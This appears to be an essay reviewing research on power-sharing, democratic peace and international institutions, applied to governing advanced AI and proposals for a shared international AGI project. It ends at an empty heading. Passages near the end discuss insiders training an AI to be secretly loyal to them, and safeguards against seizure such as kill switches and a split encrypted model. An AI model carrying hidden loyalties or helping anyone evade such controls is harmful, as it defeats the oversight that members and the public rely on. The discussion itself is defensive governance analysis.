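The best-known evidence on inclusion within states comes from Cederman, Wimmer and Min's *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010). The paper uses experts' judgements to classify politically relevant ethnic groups worldwide by their leaders' access to executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005. It then records when an armed organisation started a conflict with the government in a group's name, counting only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

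| Position of the group | Group-years | New conflicts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Conflict broke out in 0.66% of group-years for excluded groups (the last four rows) and in half that, 0.33%, for included groups. The second figure leaves out groups that ruled alone, which by definition couldn't rebel against the government. Counting them would lower it to 0.23% and overstate the benefit of inclusion. When Cederman and colleagues left out the same groups and adjusted for group size, national income, past conflict and other factors, excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as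 included groups, with a 95% range of roughly two to six.

Rebellion is rare in any one year, whether or not a group shares power, but the difference in risk accumulates over decades. If the unadjusted rates stayed constant for 50 years, an excluded group would have about a 28% chance of at least one new conflict, compared with 15% for a group that shared power.

Losing power seems to raise the risk of rebellion even more than lacking it. Groups that had lost status in the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to rebel as included groups. They loosely resemble the declining state in the bargaining model, although that state fights before its position worsens and these groups fought soon afterwards. Larger excluded groups were also more likely to rebel, presumably because they could raise bigger forces.

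### Sharing posts or limiting power

Bringing rivals into government can replace rebellion with conflict within the government. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that governments that excluded large parts of the population faced more rebellions, but that infighting became more likely when many competing elites shared power. Lebanon's main communities governed together, but civil war still broke out in 1975.

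Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, in *Power-sharing*, tested both effects with data on constitutional rules and on who actually held power. Rules that reserve seats, posts or vetoes led to governments that included more ethnic groups. Those governments faced fewer rebellions by excluded groups but more conflicts among the partners. If a country with none of these rules adopted all of them, the yearly chance of a conflict among partners would rise by 0.023 percentage points and the chance of a rebellion by excluded groups would fall by 0.017. These changes roughly cancel out, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether power-sharing works. The estimates are based on only 15 conflicts among partners and 35 with excluded groups.

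Power-sharing rules seemed to matter only through what governments did in practice. Switzerland's main parties have long governed together though the constitution doesn't require it, while many written promises elsewhere are never carried out. Bormann and colleagues cite research on peace agreements by Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson, who found that the parties carried out about 75% of agreements to share political office, 55% of those on territory and only 34.5% of those on sharing military power. If agreements to share control of military AI resemble agreements to share control of armies, many of them will probably not be carried out.

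Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, distinguish three types of power-sharing:

- **Inclusive** arrangements guarantee groups a place in central government, which is narrower than giving everyone affected a real share in decisions.
- **Dispersive** arrangements give powers to regions.
- **Constraining** arrangements limit what any party or group in office can do, for example through civil liberties and independent courts.

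They found that only constraining arrangements made civil war less likely. They argue that a reserved ministry mainly benefits the minister, while a working court also protects ordinary people from the government. People with that protection have less reason to join a rebellion, so rebel leaders find it harder to recruit them. According to Bormann and colleagues' summary of the same results, inclusive arrangements also made civil war less likely, but only in countries that had recently had one.

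Research on elections supports the same conclusion. Inkstick's *Checking in on Democratic Peace Part I* describes a finding that making leaders more answerable to voters doesn't reduce the risk of civil war in countries where no other institution restrains election winners. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016) found in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* that the three types of powersharing also differ in how well they help democracies survive.

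### Partial democracies

Many studies find that countries halfway between autocracy and democracy have the highest risk of civil war, which suggests that more inclusion does not always mean less violence. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen and colleagues used data from 1816 to 1992 and found few civil wars in either firm democracies or harsh autocracies. The regimes in between were the most prone to civil war, even when they had had time to settle after a change of regime. One explanation is that such regimes are open enough for opponents to organise but not open enough to satisfy them.

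*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, covers civil wars and the collapse of democracies from 1955 to 2003. The regimes at highest risk were partial democracies with factionalism, where parties compete for power mainly to benefit their own group. These regimes' odds of instability were about 30 times those of full autocracies.

The way researchers measure democracy may have produced part of this pattern. Most of these studies use the Polity index, which scores countries from −10 to +10. James Vreeland pointed out in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008) that a country could receive a middling score partly because its politics were violent, which makes it circular to then find more violence in middling countries. When he removed the components of the index that caused this problem, the link between middling scores and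 civil war disappeared. This is a serious problem for Goldstone's result too, because factionalism is one of the categories Vreeland criticised. However, Goldstone's team used data from two years before each crisis, so they are less likely to have just measured the crisis itself.

More recent work still finds the broad pattern, but it is weaker than the early studies suggested. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 statistical studies and found that democracy modestly reduces internal conflict. Durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful, and hybrid regimes are more prone to conflict. Brookings (2017) likewise reports that countries with strong records on democracy and human rights have far fewer civil wars than hybrid regimes. It suggests that inclusive politics gives potential rebels another way to settle their grievances.

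A country has to pass through the middle scores to become a full democracy, but the transition may be less dangerous than those scores suggest. *Democracy and Conflict* measures conflict from reports in *The New York Times* and estimates that transitions to democracy reduce it by an average of 12.8% in the short run. This measure is imperfect because reporters may cover a country differently once it opens up.

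### Did peace come first?

Governments don't adopt institutions at random, and this can distort the evidence in either direction. Suppose that tense countries have a 20% chance of civil war over some period, calm countries have a 5% chance, and sharing power halves the risk. If all the tense countries share power and none of the calm ones do, the countries that share power will have a 10% chance of war and the others 5%, so power-sharing will appear to double the risk.

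*Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* found this kind of bias in real data. Governments share power with groups they think might rebel. After accounting for this, the paper found that power-sharing works much better than its reputation suggests. Cederman and colleagues' estimate of the danger of exclusion could therefore be too low.

The bias probably runs the other way for courts and civil liberties. In the same example, suppose that independent courts have no effect on war, but only calm countries build them. Countries with courts would still have a quarter of the risk of the others. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) found that constraining institutions are comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil wars, while inclusive ones are common there. Gates and colleagues' main finding is therefore the one that selection could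 most easily exaggerate. Their explanation is still persuasive, because constraints on winners address a known commitment problem. However, a country can't necessarily import courts that work.

### The democratic peace

Democracies rarely if ever go to war with each other. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review by Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, traces research on this pattern to Dean Babst. In 1964, Babst examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

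Researchers disagree about why democracies rarely fight one another. Some think democracies apply their own habits of compromise to one another. John Owen argues that peace depends on whether each side sees the other as liberal, which would explain why Britain and the United States fought in 1812. Fearon argues that voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, so democratic leaders threaten only when they mean it and other governments take them seriously. The risk of punishment by voters would do little to prevent a conflict over AI if governments acted through secret projects and covert sabotage, which voters couldn't see.

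Other researchers doubt that democracy is the cause. Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought, including one in 1861 after an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail ship. He concluded that the two sides backed away because of their interests and relative power, and found little sign of a norm against fighting another democracy. Erik Gartzke attributes the peace between democracies to economic development, open financial markets and shared interests.

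#### Recent tests

Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, found that a hidden cause could explain away the link between democracy and peace only if it were at least 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. A factor present in 2% of other pairs, for example, would have to be present in 94% of democratic pairs, and one present in more than about 2.1% of other pairs could not explain the link by itself. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

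The comparison with smoking can mislead, because smoking has a known biological effect and each smoker is a separate case, whereas countries choose their enemies partly according to who else is fighting. *Triangulating War* (2018) looks at whole networks of conflict instead of separate pairs of countries. Two countries that share an enemy have a reason to stay on good terms whatever their form of government. Once the analysis accounts for common enemies, the statistical support for the democratic peace vanishes, and pairs of democracies even seem more prone to conflict than pairs with only one democracy. But democracies may have enemies in common partly because they are democracies, in which case adjusting for common enemies removes some of democracy's own effect on conflict.

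*Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* (Chiba and Gartzke, 2021) describes a general dilemma in estimating democracy's effect on conflict. Researchers have to adjust for countries' common interests if those interests lead countries to become democratic, but adjusting for them hides part of democracy's effect if democracy creates them. The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which of these researchers assume.

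They tried to avoid the dilemma by finding something that affects democracy but has no direct effect on war. They chose the average number of children per woman, because countries with lower fertility are more likely to become democratic. They then estimated how the differences in democracy that fertility predicts relate to conflict between neighbours from 1960 to 2010. In this analysis, democracies were more likely than non-democracies to attack democracies.

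The result depends on the assumption that fertility affects conflict only through democracy. Chiba and Gartzke tested this assumption in several ways, but it remains uncertain because countries with low fertility are richer and have fewer young men of fighting age. Their analysis also counts militarised disputes rather than wars, so it doesn't overturn the observation that democracies hardly ever fight wars with each other.

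The pattern of peace between democracies is very strong, but researchers still dispute its cause. Democracy probably contributes, but nobody knows how much of the peace would survive without the alliances, trade and shared enemies that go with democracy.

#### What it means for the AI race

Even if democracy is the whole explanation, it doesn't apply to the United States and China, because only one of them is a democracy. Democracy Action Lab's review notes that democracies start conflicts with non-democracies. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found in 1989 that democracies were no less likely than other countries to start or join disputes, but were less likely to let them escalate to war. Bremer's finding that democracies are more peaceful in general depends on the measure of democracy used, according to *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*.

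The research is more reassuring about relations between democracies. Britain, France and Japan have less to fear from an American lead in AI than China does, as long as the United States stays democratic. An AI-enabled coup in the United States would remove that reassurance for all three.

### International organisations

Studies disagree about whether belonging to the same international organisations makes states less likely to fight. *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace* (Pevehouse and Russett, 2006) found that organisations made up largely of democracies do much more than others to keep the peace between their members, including members that aren't democracies. It suggests that such organisations help governments make credible promises, settle disputes and get used to behaving peacefully.

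An organisation of democracies includes people through their own governments, but it leaves out many countries and so doesn't include everyone it affects. Pevehouse and Russett's finding therefore supports an AI partnership among democracies as a way to keep peace among its members. It isn't evidence of how excluded countries would react, and in an AI race they are the ones most likely to attack.

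Karreth argues in *Costs and Commitment* that organisations reduce conflict when they can penalise members that use force. A development bank that could withhold loans might therefore do more for peace than a forum where every country has a vote. *Power Positions* adds that membership creates a hierarchy, because some states are central to many organisations and others belong to few. States' positions in this hierarchy affect which of them come into conflict, so joining more organisations doesn't always bring peace.

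Selection is a problem here as well, because states that already get on are more likely to join the same organisations. *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006) argues that countries becoming democratic are especially likely to join, because their leaders have trouble convincing others that the reforms will last. If those countries are later peaceful, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the organisation, the reforms or the leaders who wanted both.

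### Does legitimacy make people comply?

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reports a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and their views of legitimacy depended more on whether the authorities treated people fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. If that holds for political disputes, a fair procedure could persuade losers to accept a result even when no way of dividing what is in dispute would satisfy them.

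The evidence that fair treatment causes the obedience is weaker. People who already obey the law may have better experiences with the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and concluded that it had not established a causal link. Experiments have given mixed results. When Australian police followed a script designed to make roadside breath tests feel fairer, drivers thought better of the police. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied.

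States also sometimes accept rulings against their interests. In 1994 the International Court of Justice decided that the Aouzou Strip, over which Libya and Chad had fought, belonged to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops within four months. But both governments had agreed to go to court. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling, although it had ratified the treaty that set up the procedure. Powerful states seem to comply mostly when they have decided that a dispute isn't worth fighting over. A dispute over a decisive lead in AI would be much harder to settle in court.

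#### Popular wars

Legitimacy can also make war easier. In October 2002 Congress voted by large majorities to authorise the invasion of Iraq, and about seven in ten Americans supported it when it began the following March. The Iraqis, who suffered most of the deaths, had no say. The men of Mytilene likewise had no vote when the Athenian assembly, which was open to every male citizen, first decided to kill them.

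An international body's approval can also raise public support for a leader who uses force. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004) that Council support for a use of force raised an American president's approval rating by up to nine percentage points. This may be good if the Council approves only justified wars, but legitimacy increases support for whatever the institution decides. A popular national AI project could therefore give its government more freedom to threaten other countries.

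Public opinion may restrain some wars. Chiba and Gartzke discuss experiments in which people in democracies were less willing to support an attack if the target was also a democracy. A repeat of the experiment in China found that people there were also less willing to support attacking democracies, but public opinion has less influence there on whether the government goes to war.

### Institutions that hold AI

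No study appears to have tested whether the inclusiveness of an institution holding AI affects conflict. It is hard to see how anyone could do so yet, because international institutions hold hardly any AI and there has been no known war over AI. Research on AI governance has so far dealt mostly with what would make such governance legitimate and what the public would accept.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), argue that legitimate governance of AI requires at least minimal democracy as well as good results, so that the people it affects have some part in it. They find that much of today's global AI governance lacks this. They also distinguish governance of AI from governance by AI, and argue that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would make governance less legitimate. Their argument is about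 normative legitimacy, so it gives reasons to include people whether or not inclusion prevents wars.

Experiments on public support have mainly concerned governance by AI. In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate, but they rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. This suggests that a body could use a lot of AI without losing public acceptance if people stayed visibly in charge. It doesn't show whether citizens or governments would obey such a body in a crisis.

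Public trust is also a poor guide to which institutions would keep the peace. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the US military to develop AI. Confidence in university researchers was about the same, and confidence in technology companies was lower. Americans' trust in a US military AI project is unlikely to make Chinese planners feel less threatened by it.

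#### Which findings carry over

The finding on groups that lose power probably applies best to states, because bargaining theory predicts the same for them. If it applies, the most important parties to include are those that are strong enough to fight and are losing power. A body that gave seats to a hundred countries without any AI, but not to the country the leader was overtaking, would be inclusive but do little to prevent war between great powers.

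The finding on infighting may also apply to partners who share a superintelligence, and their infighting could be worse. They might be fighting over permanent control of everyone else, rather than over ministries and budgets as partners in a coalition government do, so each would have a much stronger reason to seize the superintelligence first.

Constraints on those in power have the best record of reducing conflict inside countries, but AI may make them harder to enforce. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume the rulers and the ruled are roughly equal in intellect. Parliaments can delegate decisions to central banks because they can follow what the banks do, judge the results and take the power back. Rost finds that a superintelligent AI with limited authority to govern would fail four of six tests of acceptable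 government. Two of the failures, in keeping its authority within limits and coping with stress, might be fixed by better design. The other two are that citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons and would have no effective way to contest its power. Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

Rost is writing about an AI that governs, but people who controlled a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over the courts and legislators meant to restrain them. He also warns that separate safeguards could fail together because they all depend on the same ability to understand the system. If a court, an auditor and a legislature each had an independent 70% chance of noticing an abuse, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all relied on the same team of experts, and that team had a 70% chance of noticing the abuse, they would miss it 30% of the time.

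In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that the public, the state, companies and AI systems themselves share the work of checking AI, with power divided among them as in a federal constitution. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy and leave other political systems for separate study, so their proposal offers little help with China, or with an international body that included both China and the United States. Within a democracy, these checks would be more independent if several groups could use the best AI systems, as Davidson and colleagues propose.

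## Would shared international control of advanced AI reduce the risk of war?

Checks within a democracy give foreign governments little protection, since foreigners have no part in them. An international body could give rival countries a say over the most advanced AI. Proposals differ on whether it would inform governments and bring them together, set limits on AI and verify that countries keep to them, or own frontier AI and run the project that builds it.

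Different forms of shared control address different causes of war. Better information can prevent misjudgements, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem. Verified limits could slow a power shift. Joint ownership would do the most to address the commitment problem, because the new capability would no longer belong to one side, but it would also require governments to give up the most.

### What exists now

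The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither can make rules. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel for three years, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, AP (2026) reported. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts.

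The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its main warning is that policymakers need evidence but may have it only when it is too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

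The Dialogue first met in Geneva a few days later. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the United States took part at working level. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first; most other groups put safety first. A forum open to every country will spend much of its time on what most countries want, and few of those countries could start or stop a war over AI.

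The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, also have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up, with the aim of keeping AI development beneficial, safe and fair, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and ten African countries among the founders, and the Russian site Klerk.ru puts the later total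 at 38 signatories. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29. Soon after the signing, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO offered more show than clear commitments.

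The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica. By the end of June, 24 signatories had endorsed its non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, but neither group includes the other's leader.

| Role | AI bodies in late 2026 | Examples from other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Inform and convene | UN panel, Global Dialogue, WAICO | |
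| Set and verify limits | None worldwide, though the European Union regulates its own market | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Own or run the technology | None at the frontier | Baruch Plan (never adopted), Intelsat |

### What earlier bodies teach about inclusion

#### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone couldn't police national nuclear industries, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The committee proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants within their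 own borders.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to a UN commission that June. Under his terms, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, the destruction of all bombs within three months, and controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or to let a foreign authority own and inspect parts of its economy. In December the commission approved the plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

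Either plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. This is the commitment problem again. A seat on the authority would not have solved it for the Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted on important matters. Perhaps no terms would have worked, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

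#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, but it owns no dangerous plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, while the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs. Almost every country has joined, which shows that countries can accept an arrangement that treats them very unequally. Many apparently thought it worthwhile because it also restrained their neighbours and gave them access to civilian technology.

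Inspections have a mixed record of preventing attacks. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 although the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from them, so Israel's distrust had some basis. In early 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, and the United States invaded anyway. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had prepared the attack long before, but inspectors' findings can also help to justify a war.

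#### Intelsat

Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as a precedent for sharing a technology in which the United States leads. The United States could have built the system alone, but it shared ownership, mainly because it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and because the likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T.

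In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of the United States and of other members holding 12.5% of all votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so some European support was also necessary. For some of these decisions, the 12.5% requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement, so the United States could then proceed without European support if the other three countries agreed.

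The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The United States was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway as other countries caught up. Forethought recognises that a country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to honour a promise to reduce its share later.

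The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a small rival system in 1971. The United States had deliberately bypassed the UN because it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country there. Leaving out the main rival did no obvious harm, but Intelsat carried international telephone calls, which threatened no country's survival, and armed forces had their own satellites. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can share a valuable technology on unequal terms, but it is weak evidence of how an excluded rival would react to a shared superintelligence.

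### An international AGI project

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) draws on Intelsat in its proposal for building AGI. The United States would run the project from day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions.

#### Why the first project might become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason why it matters so much who governs the project. Whoever first builds AGI has to decide what values and instructions it follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final say, including over future changes. If the project does this and developers can make AI follow the board's instructions, the board will control the AGI and every system the AGI helps to build.

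If AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It could choose to return power to others, but nobody could force it to. It would in effect be a world government, even if its founders had meant only to set up a research programme.

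Whether an AI project could end up governing the world depends on how fast its AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. It also depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government could stop it. Other countries might check a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to check, since it would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

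A coalition that controls advanced AI might not be safer than a single country. Its members can restrain one another, but outsiders have less chance of restraining a coalition than one country acting alone. The Chinese government might reasonably fear a coalition's project more than an American one.

#### What design this favours

Forethought argues that the possibility of a world government makes certain features more desirable:

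- **Government leadership.** Companies' rules were never meant for political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Governments would probably take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without other countries.
- **Several governments.** If one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.
- **A coalition of democracies.** The United States is unlikely to accept a global democracy, and insisting on one might lead it to go alone.
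- **Interim rules.** People could design permanent ones later, after more thought and with help from AI.
- **Fixed and weighted votes.** With one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

Forethought also wants outsiders to receive benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but outsiders would find those promises as hard to believe as a single leader's.

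Part of the argument for including only democracies is about how many people are represented. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

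The arithmetic is about how many moral views the project would represent, which is a poor guide to the risk of war. The governments the project leaves out include China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal models, neglect safety or attack.

Forethought calls its conclusions weakly held and closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and it doesn't plan to pursue this line of research. It claims only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are desirable overall. It also admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations change.

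#### A draft constitution

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a detailed proposal but warns that many of the details are surely wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might later join.

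The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

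The two-thirds vote threshold might restrain the United States less than it seems to. If companies bought all of the 23%, and the reserved 10% carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%, enough to meet the threshold alone. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree protects allies more, because any four founders could block a major decision. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves this requirement out of its voting rule, perhaps by oversight, which could leave the other founders with no formal power.

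The project would have a monopoly on the most advanced training. A country that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought hopes the monopoly would let the project slow down when AI became dangerous, and Forethought would accept reaching AGI sooner in return for that control. The interim rules would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. If Forethought is right about how fast power could shift, five years might be long enough for the strongest member to gain so much power that any later negotiation would be pointless.

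### With or without China

A coalition of American allies would be easier to set up because its members already trust one another with secrets. But like a merged Western project, it could look like a bid for dominance, since it would combine the allies' chips, talent and money and demand that everyone else stop. Forethought accepts that including China and other competitors could reduce racing and the risk of war, though it would slow negotiations and make sharing technology harder.

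In a footnote to his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions that even a coalition without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they thought America's allies would moderate it. They would have to believe that the allies could stop the United States and would want to. It seems doubtful that the allies could do so under rules that give the United States a majority of the votes. Whether they would want to would depend on the issue, since Japan, for instance, has its own disputes with China.

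Forethought would invite China to join later by buying shares, which would give it income and information but not safety. Even if China bought the whole 23% for sale, the United States and the other founders would still hold 67% and could outvote it on everything.

Different voting weights and thresholds could protect it. In an invented example, a project gives 40 votes to the United States, 25 to its allies as a bloc, 25 to China and 10 to everyone else.

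| Votes needed out of 100 | Can the United States and its allies act against China? | Who can block a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Yes | Nobody |
| At least 67 | Only with the support of everyone else | The United States |
| At least 80 | No | The United States, its allies or China |

China's share is the same in every row, but it can be outvoted in all but the last. Protecting China from being outvoted makes deadlock more likely. If each of the three blockers independently supported 80% of proposals, only about half would pass.

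The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if a vote fails. If the project needs 80 votes to release a new system, a veto protects whoever fears that system. But if it needs 80 votes to punish a member for secretly training its own AI, a veto protects that member. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment for this reason, while the Soviet Union feared that a hostile majority would decide who had cheated. A project could require 80 votes to take a dangerous step and only 25 to pause it. In the example, each of the three blockers could then pause the project alone. Pausing is safe if nobody else is racing but dangerous if outsiders are catching up.

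Giving an authoritarian government a share of control also has a moral downside. China could block a dangerous weapon, but it could also block protections for free speech in the AI's instructions or demand help with surveillance. One compromise would give China a veto over military uses, changes to whom the AI obeys, and expansion of the project, but not over ordinary research. That would address the fears most likely to cause a war while limiting China's influence over everything else. Deciding what the veto covers would be difficult, because a discovery in ordinary research might have military uses.

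Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems ready for such a bargain. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but American officials have so far objected even to a panel that only writes reports. Offering China a veto over American AI would require a far greater change in policy, which might follow an accident that frightened both governments.

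### Could anyone keep a shared project under control?

#### Seizure

Voting rules protect members only while the strongest member obeys them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the American government could send in troops once the AGI was ready. Forethought suggests giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres, and splitting the encrypted model among the founders so that two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it.

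Splitting the model and adding a kill switch both leave gaps. A model must normally be unlocked before it can run, so splitting it protects stored copies better than a working system. The host might disconnect a kill switch before anyone used it. If any one leader could use the switch, a single hacked or hostile government could shut the project down. Requiring all the leaders to agree would let the United States veto its own punishment.

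Even imperfect protection against seizure can prevent a war. In the earlier bargaining example, a jump in one side's chance of winning from 50% to 90% leads to war when fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. Suppose that a shared project keeps the sides equal unless the host seizes it, that the host has only one opportunity to do so, and that a seizure would produce the same jump. Peace is then possible as long as the other side puts the chance of seizure below about 21%. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it suggests that partial safeguards could help a great deal if rivals believed in them.

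Insiders could also take over without soldiers, by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. The draft treaty would forbid AI that is loyal to one country or person. Staff from several countries would find it harder to agree on a conspiracy and easier to report one, and rival governments would have good reason to examine the training closely. But employing people from several countries would also make it harder to keep secrets from spies.

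#### Slow decisions

Intelsat's interim agreement took two years from the American law that authorised it, and the permanent agreement took about four years from the start of negotiations. Another paper in Forethought's series proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and use that time to draft treaties with other countries. This is far less time than Intelsat needed, and much more would be at stake.

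Governments could draft the agreements in advance, and a professional manager could take most decisions without a vote, as an American company did for Intelsat. Slowness also matters less if the project has a real monopoly, because no rival can overtake it while its members deliberate. A coalition that left out a strong rival would have the same bureaucracy, but that rival could overtake it.

#### A single target

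A shared project would be an attractive target, as a merged Western one would. Spreading the data centres over several countries would make sabotage less decisive but leave more sites to guard. Members would also have less reason to attack. If China owned part of the project and hosted some of its data centres, it would destroy its own property and lose access by bombing the project. An excluded China would not have that reason for restraint, and if it attacked data centres in Germany or Japan, it could draw in countries that might have stayed out of a fight between China and the United States.

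#### Weak verification

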